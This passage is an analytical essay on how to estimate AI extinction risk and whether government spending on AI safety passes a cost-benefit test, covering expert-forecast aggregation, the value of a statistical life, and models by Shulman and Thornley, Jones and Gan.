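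The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which the median member of the public put extinction by AI at 2 percent. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. Professional forecasters' answers would presumably change less. titotal also suspects that some high answers come from misplaced modesty. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may think it overconfident to give a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years less than a 5 percent chance, though the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

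Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, because people can check those within a few years. So their objection applies mostly to the last step of the argument, from rapid progress to mass death.

### Who has to prove what

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still estimate probabilities, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction, and readers can't tell whether that means 55 percent or 95. Numbers also make changes of mind visible. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Russia a 34 percent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70 percent by 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded thirteen days later. This example supports forecasts of war, which has happened many times before, much more than it supports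 forecasts of extinction, because putting a number on a belief makes it clearer but doesn't necessarily make it better founded.

A reader of the essay made a more damaging point in the comments. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it's too small to justify restrictions, or that restrictions would make it worse. The essay responds in a footnote that it examines only the reasons why forecasts might be too high because people use high forecasts to argue for limiting freedom, and whoever wants to limit freedom has to make the case.

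Price (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, and that people who want to dismiss it have to show that it is improbable enough. Price gives the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 with seven people aboard. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers there thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Neither group had large trials to go on, but they still had to decide whether to launch. Price thinks there is no alternative to rough expert probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the choices.

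The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Price borrows a comparison from a fellow philosopher, Heather Douglas. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it rarely convicts an innocent one, while an emergency room treats many false alarms as possible heart attacks so that it rarely misses a real one. Narayanan and Kapoor want something like the court's standard for AI policy, and Price wants the emergency room's. But even emergency doctors need more evidence for some treatments than for others. Chest pain alone justifies a blood test, but not open-heart surgery. Similarly, a shaky estimate could justify watching AI companies more closely without justifying a halt to their work.

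The essay advises governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The second requirement is too strict. A sprinkler does no good in a house with a negligible chance of fire, so the rule would forbid every measure whose only benefit is preventing the disaster, however cheap. An important part of the argument still holds. If an expensive policy makes sense when the risk is 5 percent but not when it is 0.5 percent, a government can't defend it by citing a forecaster who estimated 5 percent.

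### How to average experts who disagree

Even a government that trusted its experts would have to choose how to combine their estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent, 1 percent and 20 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 7 percent. The geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 0.58 percent, or one-twelfth as much. Many forecasters take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives 0.63 percent. The median is 1 percent.

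A single extreme estimate can distort either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. If the most optimistic expert says one in a billion instead of 0.01 percent, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean drops to about 0.013 percent. The arithmetic mean is more easily distorted by very high estimates. A commenter on the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would lead anyone who believed it to buy many tickets.

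For decisions, though, the arithmetic mean has a big advantage. Suppose again that a $600 sprinkler halves the loss from a $300,000 fire. One surveyor puts the yearly chance of fire at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the owner thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the first is right, the sprinkler saves $1,500 a year on average and leaves the owner $900 better off. If the second is right, it saves $150 and leaves the owner $450 worse off. Buying the sprinkler therefore gains $225 a year on average, and the arithmetic mean of the two estimates, 0.55 percent, gives the same figure. With the geometric mean, about 0.32 percent, the sprinkler seems to lose $126 a year, so the owner would wrongly turn it down.

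One of the best-known attempts to show that AI risk is lower than people think is Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps towards a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 percent.

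A smaller example helps to show what happened. Take two steps, and suppose that for each step half of the experts say 10 percent and half say 90. Random picks give four equally likely products: 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Three of the four are below 10 percent, and their geometric mean is 9 percent. But their arithmetic mean is 25 percent, just what we get by averaging each step first and multiplying 50 percent by 50 percent. Spreading out the uncertainty hasn't made the catastrophe any less likely. In the full survey, the arithmetic mean of the random products was about 9.6 percent. (It was below 18.7 because that figure came from averaging the odds geometrically at each step, which pushes answers that are mostly high even higher.)

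Critics also objected to mixing one person's answers with another's. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest, and the steps themselves may be linked, since an AI that is hard to align could also be hard to contain. If each expert in the small example is consistently optimistic or pessimistic, the only possible products are 1 and 81 percent, and the arithmetic mean rises to 41 percent. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3 percent and the geometric mean 2.3 percent. titotal illustrates the problem with a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming an even chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination, and the most likely mistake was ignoring that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive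 the next.

Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, however, report that geometric averages of the odds have been more accurate than arithmetic means on real questions from Metaculus. This matters because more accurate probabilities are also better for decisions. The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If each has different evidence, an extreme estimate may reflect something the others don't know, and the geometric mean gives it more influence. If they hold rival views of how the world works and at most one is right, the arithmetic mean is better. AI risk looks much more like the second case, because few people in the 2022 tournament changed their minds and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview.

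The 1.6 percent figure probably understates what those 42 people believed, though they were hardly a neutral sample. Bates doesn't treat 1.6 percent as safe, and remarks that a 1.6 percent chance of dying would make anyone think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Averaging can't help if all the experts rely on the same faulty argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the full probability is

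*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The second half of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

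A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in the report is a low estimate. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also examined a calculation that a particle collider in New York State had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps, so if each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the safety argument. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people could only be alive to observe a planet that had survived. When the researchers corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was still tiny.

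Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises very low estimates of danger, lowers very high ones, and hardly affects those in between. A hypothetical sceptic argues that AI progress is bound to stall, so the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. If that argument has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 1 percent, the sceptic's estimate should rise to about 0.1 percent, a thousand times higher. A hypothetical pessimist is 95 percent sure of catastrophe. If the pessimist's argument has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 5 percent, the estimate should fall to 77 percent.

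It is unclear where the 1 percent should come from. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, we can't use a model to work out how likely it is to be wrong, or how great the risk would be if it were. The formula is therefore better for rejecting estimates than for producing them. It takes far more than a plausible argument about chips or data to justify a one-in-a-billion chance of an AI catastrophe. Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that their argument is mistaken and we should accept the safety report's estimate, the risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

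### Ranges and thresholds

It may be a mistake to want a single number. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that with advanced AI we can't list everything that might go wrong, let alone give each possibility a probability. They propose a method based on terrorism insurance. American insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, and one official scenario describes a car bomb full of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the direction of the wind. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, a separate team of underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much loss it would cause, and the teams would keep repeating the process. This would produce a distribution of possible losses. The underwriters would still be guessing, but other people could read and criticise the chain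 of events behind each guess, which goes some way towards the explanation that the critics say governments owe.

Even a wide range can settle a decision if it lies entirely above or below the break-even probability, above which a measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost. For the $600 sprinkler, this is 1 in 250. An owner who knows only that the chance of fire is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 should buy the sprinkler, and doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the chance is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, the owner should not buy it.

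The three experts whose AI estimates are 0.01, 1 and 20 percent could also agree on many measures. All three should support a measure that breaks even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, and all three should oppose one that breaks even at 30 percent. How we average their estimates matters only when they disagree, as they would over a measure that breaks even at 2 percent. The decision then depends on which average we use, because the arithmetic mean is about 7 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.6 percent.

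Ord and colleagues applied a threshold of this kind to the Large Hadron Collider without estimating its risk. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people were alive, the chance of it destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be under 0.15 percent. They argued that nobody had given a good reason to think it was that low, though they didn't claim it was higher.

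Thresholds still involve guesswork, because somebody has to choose the ends of the range. If we include the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, very few measures will pass at the low end. Forecasts also tend to include whatever people are expected to do about the danger. If astronomers were certain that we would deflect any asteroid heading for us, they would put the chance of extinction by asteroid at about zero, but that would not be a good reason to cancel the deflection programme. We should therefore compare the break-even probability with the chance of disaster *without* the measure. For AI this is hard to estimate, as another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

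When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, it may be worth finding out more before choosing. The owner with two surveyors gains $225 a year on average by buying the sprinkler now. An inspector who could say for certain which surveyor was right would raise that to $450, since the owner would buy only when the chance of fire was 1 in 100. The inspection is therefore worth up to $225 a year, which the owner couldn't work out from the average of 0.55 percent alone. Bates likewise recommends spending much more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low, starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

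## Testing whether preparation is worth its cost

To find a break-even probability for AI, like the sprinkler's 1 in 250, we need to know how much risk a programme removes and what that is worth in dollars. The dollar value is hard to set because deaths, unlike houses, have no market price. Governments face the same difficulty when they decide whether to build a crash barrier, and economists have a standard way of dealing with it.

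### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each take a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying this year, in return for an extra $1,000 in pay. On average, the added risk will kill one of them, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It measures how people trade money against small risks to themselves, and it doesn't imply that a person would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

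US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from wages for risky work. Researchers can also look at what people pay for bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk, as European agencies tend to do. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the department adjusts it for prices and incomes. For 2021, the department's main figure was $11.8 million, but the range was wide, from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

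In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the monetary value of lives saved when it sets rules on fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Harvard's Salata Institute objects that even a wide range of possible benefits is more useful than no figure. That seems right, because leaving lives out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing them at zero.

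### What $400 billion would have to achieve

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley apply this ordinary method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a disaster in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so an American's chance of dying in such a disaster, if one happens, is at least five in nine. Multiplying that by the 0.1-point reduction gives a drop of at least 0.055 percentage points in each American's risk of dying this way during the decade.

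| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> | $646 billion |

The last step is to discount future benefits, which agencies count for less than immediate ones. Shulman and Thornley use a rate of 7 percent a year, the highest that American regulators have to consider. They also assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. Even so, the package returns $1.60 for every dollar spent. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion.

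These are deliberately cautious choices. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit exceeds $8 trillion. But if the government values a year of healthy life at $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At the $50,000 that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and never had a principled basis.

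The calculation depends most on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing in whatever we are unsure about, and they think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar, but whether it is depends on how dangerous the decade would be without the package. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war), which combine to about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Removing 0.1 points would then mean preventing one such catastrophe in eighteen, and removing 0.5 points would mean preventing more than a quarter of them. If the true risk is a tenth as large,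 the package would have to prevent more than half of them to remove even 0.1 points.

Very little of the proposed spending is for AI. Shulman and Thornley list measures costing about $320 billion in total, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion is for nuclear measures, and up to another $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley argue that the biological measures would pay for themselves by preventing pandemics no worse than COVID-19, so a reader could accept the whole package and still doubt that the AI part does any good.

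It is therefore better to test the AI part separately. On the same cautious assumptions, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so spending $10 billion breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's 10 percent for the century implies an AI risk of about 1 percent per decade, and the $10 billion would have to remove only about 1/680 of that risk. If the risk is 0.1 percent per decade, it would have to remove 1/65. These are modest requirements, but the spending isn't guaranteed to meet them, because research on the wrong problem doesn't reduce the risk.

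### Why Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations

A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent future generations from existing. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often treat this as the main reason to prevent one. Shulman and Thornley share much of that concern but think it is a bad basis for government policy. Many people don't believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and those who do could justify almost any sacrifice to prevent that loss.

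To see how the argument overshoots, suppose we count a thousand future people for each person now alive, and give them all equal weight. A risk reduction of 0.1 points, worth $646 billion before, is now worth $646 trillion, or about twenty years of everything the United States produces. A government that reasoned like this could pay scientists high salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies. It could build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world and trained to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it all. Voters would throw it out. (Stakes that large also invite Pascal's mugging.)

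Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same safety, because the best measures for protecting the distant future also save many lives soon, and because each additional measure achieves less than the one before. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and monitoring waste water would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point from the total risk, but whichever comes second would remove only a quarter of a point.

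Refuges for a few survivors are an exception, since they help future people much more than present ones. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to give. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion.

### Jones's model

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, also leaves out future generations but reaches far larger sums. Jones begins with COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent. The United States responded by reducing activity, and lost about 4 percent of its GDP (the value of everything it produces in a year) as a result. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as COVID-19, so Jones suggests similar spending could be worthwhile.

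The comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid dying, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on AI. Jones concedes that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount for COVID-19. Someone who stayed at home in 2020 also lowered their own risk immediately, as the economist Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, whereas a safety laboratory protects everyone or no one. And the country bore most of the COVID-19 cost over a year or two, while Jones is considering a decade of spending on AI.

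Jones also starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of roughly $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that would be about 5 percent of GDP each year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones builds a model to work out how much to spend when money removes only part of it.

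In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and spends *x* of it on reducing the risk. They choose *x* to make the following as large as possible:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

The first term is the satisfaction they get from what they consume before the danger arrives. *V* is the value of the rest of their life after that, *β* discounts it because it lies in the future, and *δ*(*x*) is the chance that AI kills everyone and they never get it. More spending lowers both *δ* and present consumption. Jones assumes that the risk falls like this:

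*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*ax*</sup>

Spending can remove at most a share *φ* of the original risk *δ*<sub>0</sub>. This removable part shrinks towards zero as spending rises, and *a* sets how quickly. To choose *a*, Jones asks what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

| What Jones has to assume | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
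|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything (*δ*<sub>0</sub>) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove (*φ*) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (*ξ*) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
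| Weight of next year's wellbeing compared with this year's | 0.99 | Fixed |
| How fast extra consumption loses its value (*θ*) | 2 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

The figure of 180 comes from dividing $10 million by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption. A *θ* of 2 means that when people consume twice as much, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to them.

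With the baseline values, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best spending level falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the original risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent with some weight on one future generation.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs. It was exactly zero in 33.1 percent. In those runs, the risk was very low, spending did little to reduce it, or both.

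### The break-even risk, and a problem with it

Spending is worthwhile in the model if the first dollar does more good than harm. The benefit of that dollar depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk, how much of the risk is removable, and how much the rest of a life is worth. Jones's condition for spending anything at all is

*a* × *φδ*<sub>0</sub> × (value of remaining life) > 1

A typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, worth 180 years of consumption. When the danger arrives ten years later, the remaining 30 years are worth 135, or about 122 after discounting at 1 percent a year. The speed *a* is −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*) = 10 × 0.693 = 6.93, so the break-even risk is 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24 percent. Jones often uses the simpler *ξT* for *a*, which is 5 and gives a break-even risk of about 0.33 percent.

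These thresholds seem far too low, because the model's results don't fit Jones's own figures. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk. If remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption, removing that half point is worth 0.61 years of consumption. But spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption. People would be paying more than twice what removing the whole half point is worth to them, and removing only two thirds of it.

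A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. In slides from August 2025, Jones explains that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent in the baseline. That costs about $86,000 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the reduction in risk is worth $25,000 per person.

The mismatch appears to come from the length of the model's single period. Jones counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If we count all ten years of lost consumption, the break-even risk is ten times higher, at about 2.4 percent (or 3.3 percent with the approximation). At the baseline risk of 1 percent, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Optimal spending would be zero in many more of the simulations, and the 8.1 percent average would fall.

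This correction shows how much the answer depends on *ξ*, for which Jones offers no evidence. It doesn't show that AI safety is a waste of money. A year of American GDP is about $31 trillion, and a guess about the effect of spending that much is weak evidence about the effect of the first $10 billion. The break-even risk is inversely proportional to the effectiveness of the first dollars, so if they are ten times as effective as Jones assumes, it falls back from 2.4 to 0.24 percent.

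Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic about how much $400 billion would reduce the risk. On Jones's curve, that sum would lower a 1 percent extinction risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's figure is 0.1 percentage points, about 22 times as large, though it covers three kinds of disaster with a higher combined risk. Both papers conclude that governments should spend much more, but their arguments differ, and Jones's seems to rely on undercounting the cost.

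Jones's slides describe a more modest programme of $100 billion a year, a third of a percent of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that is $1 trillion. If we value each of 340 million American lives at about $6.8 million, or 122 years of consumption, the programme breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.96 percent. That is much easier to defend than spending 15.8 percent of GDP, but it still depends on an assumption about how much the spending reduces the risk.

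### Comparing the break-even risk with the forecasts

The survey-based estimate that rapid progress adds 0.56 percentage points of risk by 2050 needs adjusting before it can be used in Jones's model. Jones considers the risk that everyone dies within about ten years, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the death of more than 10 percent of people by 2050, which is 24 years away. A typical person deciding how much to pay cares about their own chance of dying, which depends on how many people the catastrophe kills.

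| If the catastrophe kills | A person's added risk of death by 2050 | Above 0.24%? | Above 0.33%? | Above 2.4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity | 0.056% | No | No | No |
| 5 billion people | 0.35% | Yes | Barely | No |
| Everyone | 0.56% | Yes | Yes | No |

Spending passes the test under Jones's original threshold of 0.24 percent if the catastrophe kills at least 43 percent of people on average, but it fails under the corrected threshold even if everyone dies. The comparison somewhat favors spending, because it treats all the risk up to 2050 as if it came within ten years. The added risk by 2030 is only 0.13 percentage points, below all three thresholds.

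The risk figure should arguably be higher, because the 0.56 points cover only the *extra* danger from rapid progress, and most safety research would also help if AI developed slowly. Including the risk from slow progress brings the total by 2050 to about 1.56 percent, still below the 2.4 percent threshold. Someone who gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance would put the total at 3 percent. By that estimate, the spending is worth its cost if the catastrophe kills about four fifths of humanity or more.

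The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package could still be worth its cost. Suppose that one in five of the catastrophes in the survey would kill 5 billion people, a proportion invented for illustration. The added risk of a catastrophe that large is then about 0.11 points. To be worth its cost, the $10 billion must remove 0.0015 points, or about a seventieth of that risk, and somewhat more if the benefit comes later than ten years from now. A sceptic about Jones's trillions could reasonably support that spending, although the money might do more good elsewhere.

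### How much safety can money buy?

When the US government spent money on COVID-19 vaccines, it knew roughly what it would get. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that the benefits of spending to reduce AI risk are much less clear, and suggests climate change as a closer parallel than the pandemic. The United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing climate change, and climate trends are easier to predict.

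Gilson (2026), reporting for Stanford's business school on Jones's work, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is more than 3,000 times what Shulman and Thornley estimated the world was spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, which was less than $100 million a year. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computers, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 of them. Nobody could find that many capable people quickly, and a government that tried would mostly push up salaries or relabel existing work.

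Large sums could more plausibly be spent on computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company during a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed. The company uses 50 percent of its chips to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. If a regulator moves chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on because knowledge gained early protects people for longer, customers lose the equivalent of about two months' service. In the model, this reduces the chance that people lose control of AI from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower.

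Gan describes these as results for a scenario built on risk judgements, and the model can't show whether safety research works that well. Still, they differ sharply from Jones's. In Jones's baseline, $31 trillion removes a quarter of the danger, while in Gan's, about two months of one company's services remove between a third and nearly half of it. Gan starts from far higher risks, which explains some of the gap, but most of it comes from different assumptions about what safety research can do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, another 2026 paper on regulating AI companies, treats the productivity of safety research as its central unknown, which seems right.

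If a government spends $1 billion on a small programme and learns that the research isn't working, it can stop there and lose no more than that. Neither kind of model includes this advantage. In Jones's model, the typical person chooses a level of spending once and keeps it up for ten years.

### From small risks to everyone at once

The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley apply it to a risk reduction that is not much larger. Their package costs each American about $1,200 over ten years and reduces their risk of death by roughly 1 in 1,800. People make trades of about that size when they choose cars or jobs.

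Scaling up from small risks is less reliable for the larger sums Jones considers. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, simple multiplication implies that they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk and $10 million to avoid certain death. Most people couldn't pay the $10 million, and many would struggle to find the $100,000. Each additional dollar is also harder to give up than the one before. Jones accounts for this through the falling value of extra consumption, but it means that the $10 million figure can't simply be carried over from small risks to very large ones.

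Chevalier instead questions whether people treat extinction as the sum of everyone's separate deaths. To see what a government will pay to reduce such a risk, she looks at US spending on finding and deflecting asteroids, which has totaled up to about $3 billion since 2015. She roughly estimates that this spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, saving about 4,000 lives in expectation. That comes to around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone with 30 years left to live.

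Americans don't necessarily value their lives at a tenth of the usual figure when the threat is an asteroid. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Voters may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and politicians get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, because it benefits from their spending whether or not it contributes. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

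Chevalier nevertheless finds it hard to dispute Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. Her evidence is about what governments do, and they could be spending too little on both asteroids and AI. Some people may also think extinction is much worse than the deaths of 8 billion individuals, because nobody would be left to carry anything on. They can include that in the calculation, but should do so explicitly rather than through a higher value per life.

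### What slowing AI down would cost

So far the costs have been in dollars. But Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, and if they delay it, people lose whatever benefits it would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to get those benefits.

Suppose that AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The table gives the highest risk that would be worth taking. That risk depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and on whether AI also cuts the death rate from other causes from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent.

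| How fast extra consumption loses its value | Acceptable risk, faster growth only | Acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (1.01) | 35% | 57.2% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The potential gains from growth can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction if becoming ten times richer improves a rich person's life nearly as much as a poor person's, but not if people soon have most of what they want. If the parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses value is set to 2, as Jones also does in the later paper, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent.

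Longer lives change the answer because people are then trading one chance of death against another. With a 1 percent death rate and 1 percent discounting, the future is worth about 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 percent risk of losing those 67 years brings the expected value back to 50, so the medical benefits alone would justify a risk of up to about that level.

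This also gives a rough estimate of the lives lost to delay. If AI really would halve a death rate of 1 percent, each year of delay would mean the deaths of half a percent of the population, as many expected deaths as a half-point risk of extinction. Those lives are lost only if AI would have become that capable, so the fair comparison is with the 4 points that rapid progress, if it happens, adds to the experts' estimate of the risk by 2050. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a year's delay is worthwhile when it removes at least half a point of that risk. If it would kill only a tenth of humanity, removing all 4 points would save an expected 0.4 percent of the population, less than the 0.5 percent lost to the delay, at least if we count only people now alive.

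There are several reasons to think this overstates the cost of delay. New medicines need trials, and better AI wouldn't halve the death rate immediately. Countries can also keep developing AI for medical research while they hold back more general systems, an option Jones mentions in the slides. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds to Jones's model the possibility that the economy grows without advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also allows for a pause for safety work, and Jones notes in the original paper that waiting may be best for as long as it still lowers the danger. According to Stanford GSB (2024), he doesn't regard any of the results as predictions or recommendations.

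Other economists doubt that slower is always safer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a line of work in which faster technology can reduce total risk by bringing the means of protection sooner.

Safety work doesn't have to delay AI, and how much it sacrifices depends a lot on where a government gets the chips for it. In Gan's model, taking chips from customers leaves every advance in capability on its original date, so the medical benefits would arrive on time. Taking them from the research that makes models more capable gives safety researchers longer to learn before each advance, but everyone waits longer for the finished AI's benefits. Gan finds that taking chips from customers usually sacrifices less if customers can use the company's research chips as soon as the takeoff is over. If those chips would stand idle, finishing early is worth less, and slowing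 the research sacrifices less for the same safety.

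## When a probability is too small to count

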